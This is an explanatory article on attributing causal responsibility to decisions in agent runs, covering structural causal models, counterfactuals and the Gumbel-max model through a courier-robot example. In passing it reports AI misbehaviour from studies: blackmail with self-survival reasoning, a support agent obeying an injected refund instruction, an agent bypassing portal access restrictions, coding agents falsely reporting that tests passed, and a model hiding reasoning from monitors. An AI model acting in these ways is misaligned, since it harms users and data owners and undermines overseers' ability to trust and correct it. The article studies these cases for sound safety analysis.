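# Which Decisions Caused the Outcome? Assigning Causal Responsibility Along an Agent's Trajectory

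## The question, the vocabulary and a small example

Causal responsibility attribution means working out which of an agent's decisions caused the result of a particular run, and how much each contributed. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that looks up customer records and issues refunds. When a run ends badly, engineers need to know what to fix. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and on the study of causation in philosophy, statistics and law.

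The question is much older than software agents. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) start from a patient who dies in hospital and ask whether the clinicians could have prevented the death by acting differently. In a malpractice case, the claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury, which lawyers call the "but for" test. This is hard to establish because nobody can go back and treat the patient again. The difficulty is milder with software agents, because they often leave a fuller record than a clinician does and engineers can sometimes run them again.

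### A courier robot and its decisions

We can define the terms using a courier robot that has to carry a parcel across a building on time and makes up to three decisions.

1. Before leaving, it charges its battery or does not. A charged robot never runs flat. An uncharged battery lasts the trip with probability 0.2, and a robot that runs flat is late.
2. It takes the left or the right corridor, choosing evenly between them. Obstacles block each corridor with probability 0.1, independently of the other corridor, and the robot finds out only after it has gone in.
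3. If it meets an obstacle, it waits or turns back. It is late either way.

The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. In the recorded run the robot charged, went left, met an obstacle, waited and was late.

That record is a trajectory, which lists the states, observations and actions of one run in order, up to the outcome. A decision is one choice of action at one step. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it knows. This robot's policy includes choosing between the corridors with equal probability.

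A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of the world in which such an agent acts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. The "Markov" assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history does not affect what comes next. The state must therefore include everything about the past that still matters, which for the robot means its position and whether it has charged. If an agent sees only part of the state and must choose based on its observations, the process is called a partially observable MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives the probability of a whole trajectory in an MDP as a product of factors, some from the policy and the rest from the environment. Given that the robot charged, the probability that it would go left and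 meet an obstacle there was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, where the 0.5 comes from the policy and the 0.1 from the building.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the Q-value of an action in a given state as the reward for that action plus the expected sum of the rewards at all later steps if the agent then follows the policy. The robot can earn a reward only by arriving on time, so each of its Q-values is the probability of an on-time arrival. Without a charge, that probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because the battery has to last and the corridor has to be clear.

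| Decision | Q-value of each option | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or skip charging | charge 0.9, skip 0.18 | charge |
| Left or right, after charging | left 0.9, right 0.9 | left |
| Wait or turn back, at an obstacle | wait 0, turn back 0 | wait |

The same vocabulary fits agents built on language models. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) defines the state as everything the model bases its decision on, namely the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The policy is the language model, which samples its next action from a probability distribution. The environment returns the results of tool calls, and a user-supplied function scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the customer's order,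 decides on a refund, issues it and sends a polite confirmation. Shah calls blaming the step that issued the money a category error, because that step followed mechanically from a decision one step earlier.

### Noise, interventions and counterfactuals

Q-values average over possible runs, but the engineer with a late parcel is asking about one run that already happened. An MDP does not contain enough information to answer. If the agent had acted differently at one step, the MDP gives the probability of each state that could have come next, but no way to infer which one would have in this run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains this gap for a setting with several agents, and it exists for one agent too.

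Their remedy, which they take over from earlier work in reinforcement learning, is to rewrite the process as a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The definition in Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, has four parts: background variables from outside the model, the variables inside the model, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are the noise. They are the unobserved random inputs that, with the equations, fix exactly what happened in a run. For the robot, let each noise term be a separate random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The main equations are then:

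- The battery lasts if the robot charged, or if the battery's noise is below 0.2.
- The robot goes left if the noise in its choice is below 0.5, and otherwise right.
- The left corridor has an obstacle if the left corridor's noise is below 0.1. The right corridor has its own noise and the same threshold.
- The parcel is on time if the battery lasts and the chosen corridor is clear.

The decisions to charge and to wait have equations of the same kind. All the randomness in the example is now in the noise, so once the noise values are fixed, the equations generate exactly one trajectory. Rewriting a random process this way is standard in control theory and causality research, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

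In these equations, the variable on the left depends on those on the right, but not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) therefore writes them with := instead of an equals sign. For example, an obstacle makes the robot late, but delaying the robot by some other means does not put an obstacle in the corridor.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from looking up past cases in which the variable happened to have that value. Bareinboim and colleagues show the difference with an imaginary clinic whose doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. Nobody in the oldest fifth recovers under either treatment,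 so the clinic's records show a recovery rate of zero for A. Yet A is the better treatment. For one value of the example's free parameter, 40 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone received A, and 30 per cent if everyone received B. An agent's logs can be misleading in the same way. Every run in which the courier robot waits ends late, but it waits only when an obstacle has already stopped it.

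A counterfactual is what would have happened in this same run, with the same noise, if something had been different. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, describes it as "same unit, same exogenous noise, one variable changed". Counterfactuals are retrospective, whereas interventions by themselves are, as Oberst and Sontag observe, forward-looking. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about an intervention, and one who wonders afterwards whether it did is asking about a counterfactual.

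The two are quite different for the robot. On any day, a charged robot that is made to go right arrives on time with probability 0.9. But whether this parcel would have been on time had the robot gone right depends on whether there was an obstacle in the right corridor on this occasion. The log doesn't record this because the robot never entered that corridor.

A log can also record every event without showing which ones caused the outcome. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that use tools, gives a short example in which an agent makes two errors and the run fails. Correcting the first error would have prevented the failure if both errors were needed to cause it, but not if either was enough on its own. The log is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the mechanism, which the equations of a structural causal model are meant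 to express.

### The single case, the general pattern and blame

People who ask which decision mattered may be asking what caused the result in this run, where choices matter in general, or who is to blame. Much confusion in the subject comes from answering one of these questions when another was asked.

Philosophers have long distinguished token causation, which concerns a single case, from type causation, which concerns causation in general. "The drought caused the famine" is a token claim about one drought and one famine, while "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a type claim about a kind of conduct and a kind of event. Neither kind of claim implies the other, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate. A golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting balls into trees does not generally cause holes-in-one.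 Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one.

*Type and Token Causality* applies the distinction to AI agents. General causal knowledge is used for prediction, while claims about a single case are used for explanation, safety assessment and assigning responsibility after the event. In one example, an agent has to push a block past obstacles. Every obstacle can affect whether the block moves, so each has a general causal relationship with the result, and a general model includes them all. But an obstacle becomes active only when it is close enough, so explaining why a particular push failed requires knowing which obstacle was in the way.

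For an agent's decisions, the general question is in which states the choice of action makes a large difference to expected reward. Researchers answer it with state importance scores, which apply to a state regardless of which action the agent took there. These scores help people decide where to test an agent hardest or where to put a human supervisor, and they apply to future runs as much as to logged ones.

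Blame depends partly on considerations that are not causal, and legal liability is a separate matter again. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish the actual causes of an outcome, which are the decisions that were critical in bringing it about, from each agent's degree of responsibility for it. They build on work by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who also distinguish responsibility from blame, because the degree of blame depends on what the agent believed about how the world works. What an agent was able to do may matter too. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a collision between two vehicles, where which one bears more of the responsibility may depend on their capabilities. The courier robot could not have known about the obstacle. If a porter left a trolley in the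 left corridor against the rules, the porter may well deserve the blame, whichever of the robot's decisions turn out to be causes.

Even for a single run, the question has to be made more precise before anyone can answer it. Mahale compared two rules on 60 simulated runs of a four-step chain. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which deciding again would still change the outcome, after which the result was inevitable. The alternative picks the step whose own action made the largest difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible and concludes that anyone who reports an attribution has to state which question it answers.

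### Why the late parcel is a puzzle

The robot's decision to charge did not make this delivery late. The battery held, and an obstacle stopped the parcel. A reviewer who ranked the robot's decisions by how much they matter in general would still put charging first by a wide margin, because it raises the probability of an on-time arrival from 0.18 to 0.9, while the options at each of the other two decisions have equal Q-values.

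The choice of corridor is nearly the opposite case. Neither corridor looked better beforehand, so the choice seemed harmless and no one could call it a mistake. But the robot met the obstacle in the corridor it picked, and the other may have been clear. The decision to wait draws a reviewer's attention for a different reason. It was the robot's last decision before the parcel was late, so anyone reading the log backwards sees it first. But turning back would also have made the parcel late.

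People tend to pick out the unusual factor as the cause and treat routine ones as background. They say that striking a match caused it to light, and seldom mention the oxygen. An obstacle is unusual in this building and going left is routine, so people may say that the obstacle caused the delay and leave out the robot's decisions. On the traditional view in philosophy, this habit reflects what people find worth mentioning, and the background factors are causes as well. Some philosophers now hold that a theory of causation should itself take account of what is normal. On either view, the obstacle is not one of the robot's decisions, so an engineer who wants to know whether any of those decisions made the parcel late still has to find out what would have happened in the right-hand corridor.

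## Fixing the outcome, the decisions and the alternatives

An engineer might ask whether the parcel would have been on time if the robot had gone right. In asking this, the engineer has already chosen lateness as the outcome, a whole trip down a corridor as one decision, and going right as the alternative to going left. Other choices can give a different answer for the same run, so an analyst should make these choices and write them down before computing anything.

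### The outcome

An outcome can be an event, a score, or a breach of a rule. Formal definitions of actual cause deal with events, and Triantafyllou and colleagues allow any true-or-false statement about what happened in the run. Measures of effect size need a number, such as the score between 0 and 1 in Shah's method. Shah prefers to compute that score by a fixed rule because a language model judge adds noise.

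The courier robot's decision to wait at the obstacle has no effect if the outcome is whether the parcel was late, but possibly a large one if the outcome is how many minutes late it was. The same thing happens with language models. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave four models a scenario in which they could blackmail someone, and sorted the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail through veiled threats to acceptance. Suppose one sentence in a model's reasoning turns explicit blackmail into a veiled threat. That sentence has an effect if the analyst compares all six categories, but not if both responses count as blackmail.

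An agent can also break a rule while doing its task well. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines. The agent met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. If the outcome is the quality of the research, an analyst would credit the workaround with whatever it added to the answer, but if the outcome is unauthorised access, the workaround is the first step to examine.

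### The unit of decision

A robot's turn into a corridor can be treated as one decision or as many motor commands. A language-model agent's run can be divided into tool calls, messages, sentences of reasoning or whole sub-plans. Changing a very small unit often makes no difference because the next one corrects it, while a very large unit can combine a sound step with a bad one. For written reasoning, *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses sentences, which are more coherent than tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time) and less likely than paragraphs to combine separate steps.

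An agent's own plans are not enough to identify its decisions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. The median session had 59 actions, while the median stated plan had six steps. In 535 sessions the agent produced both a structured task list and a prose plan, and their average overlap was only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task list usually followed the user's request and the prose plan followed the code. An analyst who wants to attribute a failure to a sub-plan therefore has to specify which of the agent's plans it belongs to.

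The unit also affects any method that divides responsibility by the number of decisions that would have to change. If the log records one wrong turn as 50 motor commands, and all 50 would have to change, each command gets a small share.

### The alternative

A decision makes a difference only in comparison with something else the agent might have done. Suppose a support agent pays a refund that it should have refused. It could have paid, refused, asked a supervisor, or reread the order history. The supervisor wrongly approves one such request in ten, and after rereading the history the agent would still have paid six times in ten. Under its policy, the agent in this state pays nine times in ten and otherwise refuses.

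| Alternative | What the agent does instead | Chance of a wrongful refund | Reduction from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Company default | Asks the supervisor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random action | Picks one of the four options evenly | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Careful operator's action | Rereads the order history | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fresh draw from the same policy | Pays with probability 0.9, otherwise refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 |

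The decision to pay accounts for the whole outcome or a tenth of it, depending on which alternative it is compared with. Comparing it with the best action shows how much a better choice would have gained. Comparing it with a fresh draw shows whether the agent was unlucky or usually pays. Here the reduction is small, which means that the agent usually pays, so the policy or what the agent was reading needs fixing. Shah uses fresh draws and contrasts them with an earlier system, AgenTracer, which replaces the recorded action with a correct one. Comparing the decision with a careful operator's is closest to the standard in a malpractice case, but someone has to decide what a careful operator would have done. Using a random action avoids that judgement but compares the decision with behaviour that nobody would want.

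*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient for sepsis and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. This probability is specific to replacing ventilation with vasopressors, and a third treatment would have its own.

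An alternative that the agent would never have produced can give misleading results. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning before the models decided whether to blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or contexts, had almost no effect. Sentences that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds reduced the blackmail rate by as much as 100 per cent. An analyst who tested only handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that doubt and ethical concern hardly affect the decision.

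### Later decisions: held as they were, or free to react

Changing one decision raises the question of what the agent does afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

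Suppose the assassin had not poisoned the water at the first chance. If later decisions can react, the assassin finds clean water at the second chance and poisons it then. The victim still dies, so the first poisoning made no difference on its own. To save the victim, the analyst has to change both the first poisoning and the later decision to leave the water alone, so leaving the water alone counts as one of the causes of death. If the analyst instead holds the later decision fixed, the water stays clean and the victim lives, so the first poisoning caused the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this second answer more intuitive.

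Holding later decisions fixed gives the wrong answer for Shah's support agent, which decided on a refund at one step and issued it at the next. If we change that decision to a refusal but keep the later steps as recorded, the refund still goes out, because issuing it is one of those steps. The decision then appears to have had no effect, and the tool call that issued the refund is blamed instead. Shah's method can identify the deciding step because it lets the agent choose again at every later step.

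Whether to hold later decisions fixed or let them react depends on how the answer will be used. An engineer deciding whether to block a particular action needs to let later decisions react, because a blocked agent may find another route, as the one at the Australian portal did. Holding later decisions fixed would make the block look more effective than it is. Holding them fixed is more useful for finding out which of the agent's actual decisions caused the damage.

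An analysis can also fix part of what follows a decision and let the rest vary. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, it often made the same point again later. Measured this way, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. The researchers then counted only the continuations in which the point never came back, leaving everything else free to vary. By this measure, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the rest.

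Let Y be the outcome score, τ the recorded run and a the alternative action. If later decisions are free to react, the effect of a is E[Y under a | τ] − Y(τ), the expected score in this same run if the agent had done a, minus the score it got. If later decisions are held, the formula is the same, but the model sets every later action to its recorded value. In the sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6 per cent of the effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted after the override, and 54.4 per cent to the change in the patient's condition. They also show that the effect with later actions held and the effect that runs only through later actions do not always add up to the total, so an analyst who needs both settings has to compute both.

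### The records each choice requires

| Choice | Records |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Final state of the environment; the scoring rule; for a breach, the rules and permissions in force at the time |
| Unit of decision | Every action in order, at the finest unit that the analyst may need, with any hand-offs between agents |
| Alternative | The exact input at that step; the actions available; their probabilities, or the model version and sampling settings needed to draw again |
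| Later decisions held | All later actions; the state of the environment or simulator at the changed step; random seeds |
| Later decisions free to react | All of these, plus a runnable copy of the agent and either working tools or a simulation of them |

Recorded tool results cover only the calls that the agent made. If the changed agent looks up a different customer, the log has no result for that call. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore ask developers to keep the state of each tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also ask for the prompts, the outside information that the model received, the exact model version, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) and the seeds. Even with the same seed, a hosted model may produce different output. A complete activity log can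 still leave gaps. Screenshots from a browsing agent, for example, may not show whether the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

An agent with a memory can act on something it stored long before the run in question. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and they say it should include every read from and write to memory. They also warn that the parts of a distributed system may have inconsistent clocks, which can leave the order of the decisions in doubt. Goli recommends that a separate policy layer make and record the authorisation for actions that need permission, so that the record does not depend on the model's reasoning.

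Operators have to plan ahead for this, whatever the law requires them to keep. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

### Why the agent's own account cannot replace the records

These steps are still needed when an agent can explain its own actions, because the explanation is another output of the same model. Language-model agents readily give such explanations, and many summarize their work unprompted. Several studies have compared these outputs with what the agents did.

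In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the final report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Bias in what the reports included is a more serious problem for attribution than omission, which is expected because a report has to be shorter than a log. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched what it did, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched through the test files, not run them.

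Agents are no better at describing their habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares 14 models' descriptions of their typical behaviour with what they did. In 96.4 per cent of answers, the models said they openly admit when they correct themselves, but they did so 22.9 per cent of the time. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models' reports about themselves changed after a change in wording that was irrelevant to the task.

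The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, looks like better evidence because it comes before the decision. Researchers often test it by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In Young's own test of 12 open-weight models, the rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so an analyst who sees only the answers misses most of them. These percentages are rough, since different ways of classifying the same responses changed the overall rate by up to 12.9 points.

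*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a fair objection to such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned, and moved it, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This suggests that the written reasoning carried the hint's influence, even though a reader could not have learned of the hint from it.

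A stated reason can also have little effect on what a model does. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing all such sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed, so an investigator who relied on them would have named the wrong cause. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in simple grid worlds, where changes in agents' stated beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the action they preferred.

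Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor could and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Outsiders may also lack access to the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, are still asking developers to give it to qualified third parties in raw form.

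The text is still worth keeping because it is part of the next step's input, which a faithful replay needs, and because it suggests which decisions to test first. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' stated reasons to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported but still useful to auditors. It proposes checking the stated reasons against the agent's actions. For example, if an agent reports that it ruled out a fault in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, its log should contain a DNS check.

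## Working out what would have happened

The log of the late delivery has no entry for the right-hand corridor. To find out whether the parcel would have arrived on time if the robot had gone right, an engineer has to combine the log with a model of how obstacles arise. In the standard calculation, the engineer infers the noise from the recorded run (abduction), changes the robot's action (action), and runs the model's equations forward with the inferred noise (prediction).

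### The three steps

The robot's equations have noise terms, each between 0 and 1, for the battery, the choice of corridor and each of the two corridors.

1. **Infer the noise.** The robot went left, so the noise in its choice was below 0.5. It met an obstacle, so the left corridor's noise was below 0.1. The run gives no information about the battery's noise, because a charged robot never runs flat, or about the right corridor's noise, because the robot never went there.
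2. **Change the action.** The engineer sets the choice of corridor to "right".
3. **Run the equations forward.** The battery lasts. The right corridor is clear unless its noise is below 0.1, so the parcel is on time with probability 0.9.

The first step applies Bayes' rule. If x is the recorded run and u is one possible set of noise values, then P(u | x) = P(x | u) P(u) / P(x). Given u, the equations determine the whole run, so P(x | u) is 1 if u reproduces x and 0 if it does not. Applying the rule therefore eliminates every set of noise values that is inconsistent with the recorded run and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Usually many sets remain, so the answer is a probability.

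Without the first step, the calculation is only a forecast for a typical trip. It gives a robot that had not charged a 0.18 chance of arriving on time. With all three steps, the chance is 0, because the obstacle was in the left corridor whether or not the robot had charged.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives a legal example. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's routine breast scans, she dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. A woman who died soon after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who died two years later, so scans were less likely to save her. A forecast ignores this difference. In the paper's calculations, it always gave a survival probability close to 1, because few women die of breast cancer in any five-year period.

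### Why transition probabilities do not settle the answer

The robot's 0.9 depends on the equations' assumption that each corridor has its own noise. Cleaners might instead close both corridors together on one trip in ten. Or the building might have a single trolley that stands in the left corridor on one trip in ten, in the right corridor on another one in ten, and in a storeroom the rest of the time. In all three cases each corridor is blocked with probability 0.1, but the counterfactuals differ.

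| How obstacles arise | Chance of being on time had it gone right, if the left was blocked | The same, if the left was clear | Average over all trips to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In both corridors at once | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| From a single trolley | 1 | 0.89 | 0.9 |

The last column is the ordinary probability of arriving on time by the right corridor, and it is the same in every row. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that averaging the counterfactual rewards over recorded runs gives the expected reward of the new policy, whichever structural causal model generated those rewards. Compatible models differ only in how they divide that average among individual runs. More delivery logs would not help choose between the models, because the robot enters one corridor per trip, but a camera in each corridor would help by showing how often both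 are blocked at once.

Oberst and Sontag demonstrate the problem with four possible next states. The states have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. One way to sample the next state is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each state and as long as its probability, and draw a single random number to pick an interval. The order of the intervals doesn't affect the probabilities, so the analyst can choose it freely.

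| Order of the states | Intervals under the recorded action | Intervals under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1: 0–0.25; 2: 0.25–0.5; 3: 0.5–0.8; 4: 0.8–1 | 2: 0–0.25; 3: 0.25–0.5; 4: 0.5–1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1: 0–0.25; 2: 0.25–0.5; 4: 0.5–0.7; 3: 0.7–1 | 2: 0–0.25; 4: 0.25–0.75; 3: 0.75–1 |

Suppose the run went to state 2. With either order, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Given that number, the alternative action would certainly have led to state 3 under the first order and to state 4 under the second. No data on states and actions could show which order is right.

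### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Of these two answers, state 3 looks odd. The alternative action lowers the probability of state 3 from 0.3 to 0.25 and leaves that of state 2 unchanged, so it is hard to see why taking it would have moved this run from state 2 to state 3.

Oberst and Sontag turn this intuition into a condition that they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of next state i under the recorded action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If state i happened, stability rules out any other state j for which

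p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

The outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, it multiplies the probability of state 2 by 1, state 3 by 0.83 and state 4 by 2.5, so the outcome could have stayed at 2 or changed to 4, but not to 3. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies that a treatment which raises the overall chance of recovery never prevents any individual's recovery, an assumption epidemiologists already used.

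Stability narrows the possibilities without always giving a single answer. To get one, Oberst and Sontag propose a particular model, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible next state j receives its own noise term gⱼ, and the next state is the one with the highest total:

next state = argmaxⱼ [ log P(j | state, action) + gⱼ ], where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

and each uⱼ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The transformation gives gⱼ a Gumbel distribution, and with noise of that kind each state wins with exactly its required probability. The model therefore fits any MDP with a finite number of states. It satisfies stability because the noise stays the same in the counterfactual, so state j can overtake state i only if its log-probability has risen by more.

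To infer the noise, an analyst can draw many sets of Gumbel values and keep those for which the recorded state wins. A faster method draws the winning total first, then draws the others below it. The analyst then adds the inferred noise to the new log-probabilities and sees which state wins. In the four-state example, the run stays at state 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.23.

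The model is convenient and many later studies adopted it, but the case for it rests on an intuition that does not always hold. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment that changes the probabilities of a "bad", "better" and "best" outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. Stability still permits a "bad" outcome under treatment, because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell. The Gumbel-max formula gives that outcome a 6 per cent chance.

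Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found a different oddity in the Gumbel-max model. In their example, a run could have gone to any of three states, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and went to the second. They ask where it would have gone from another starting point, where the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first and third states were equally likely in the recorded run and it reached neither, so there seems to be no reason to favour either. But the model raises the third state's probability from 0.6 to 0.65.

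Models other than Gumbel-max also satisfy stability. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any did, and Haugh and Singal found a range of them that give different counterfactuals.

### How the labels change the answer

For the courier robot, the Gumbel-max model gives either 0 or 0.9, depending on how the engineer names the states.

Suppose the state after the robot enters a corridor is either "blocked" or "clear", with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 in both corridors. Changing the corridor then leaves both ratios at 1. Because the state in the actual run was "blocked", stability rules out a change to "clear", so the parcel would certainly have been late if the robot had gone right.

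Now suppose the labels include the corridor, so that the states are "left, blocked", "left, clear", "right, blocked" and "right, clear". Going left can lead only to the first two, and going right only to the last two. Each label has its own noise, and the recorded run gives information only about the noise for the two left-hand labels. The noise for the right-hand labels is as uncertain as it was before the run, so the answer is 0.9. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in the Gumbel-max model the counterfactual probability equals the ordinary transition probability whenever the recorded action and the alternative have no possible next state in common.

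Both sets of labels describe the same building and predict the same rewards, since a blocked robot is late in either corridor. But using the short labels means assuming that one blockage affects both corridors, while using the long ones means assuming that blockages are separate. An engineer who picked labels for convenience would make one of these assumptions without noticing.

The same difficulty affects language models. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) represents a model's random choice of each token with the Gumbel-max formula. It reuses the noise values from the original text to work out what the model would have written after a different prompt. If nobody stored the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to sample values that would have produced the recorded text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student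 writing by recovering the noise, changing the model's input and replaying the noise on the new probabilities. Re-running the agent with fresh noise would show what it tends to do, not what it would have done on this occasion.

Replaying noise token by token favours the tokens in the original text, even when they mean something different in the new setting. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. The token-level method raises the probability of "2" and so predicts that a cautious agent would have been reckless.

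Their remedy is to infer noise for an action's meaning. The analyst defines a feature such as courage, classifies the recorded action by it, and carries the inferred noise for that feature into the new situation. If the recorded action was cautious, the method then favours the cautious options in the new situation. It needs only samples from the language model, so it works without access to the model's internal probabilities. In tests on a choice-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than the token-level method. But the analyst still has to choose the feature. A classification that is too coarse loses relevant differences, and one that is too fine is hard to interpret.

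All these methods deal with randomness in the agent's own choices. A customer's reply to a different message would depend on randomness outside the language model, which records of the sampler don't include.

### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing one model, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives. Let q be the probability of what happened, given the recorded action, and let p be the probability of the outcome of interest, given the alternative. Without further assumptions, the bounds that Lally and colleagues derive for a single step are equivalent to:

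- lowest probability = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/q)
- highest probability = min(1, p/q)

For the late parcel, q is 0.1 (an obstacle on the left) and p is 0.9 (a clear corridor on the right), so the probabilities alone give bounds of 0 and 1, which exclude nothing. If the left corridor had been clear, q would have been 0.9 and the bounds 0.89 and 1. The formulas are least informative about runs in which something unlikely happened, which is awkward for anyone investigating failures.

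These formulas replace a very large search. In the general method that Lally and colleagues started from, each value of the noise is a complete table giving the next state for every state and action. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions has about 10⁷⁷ such tables, and the method has to search over every way of assigning probabilities to them. Lally and colleagues proved that, for an MDP with no hidden common causes, the bounds depend only on the probabilities for the recorded step and the alternative one.

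Bounds can be narrow enough to be useful even for a single patient. Haugh and Singal considered two invented breast cancer patients, using probabilities calibrated to real data. Both had a clear scan and then no scans while the insurer refused to pay. The first died undiagnosed. The probability that she would have survived with regular scans was at least 0.85, and the upper and lower bounds were within about 10 percentage points of each other. The second patient's scans resumed one period before her death and found invasive cancer, and she died despite treatment. A patient under treatment has only about a 0.01 probability of dying in any half-year, so her death suggests that the cancer was aggressive. The lower bound on her probability of surviving with regular scans was close to 0, and the range was wide.

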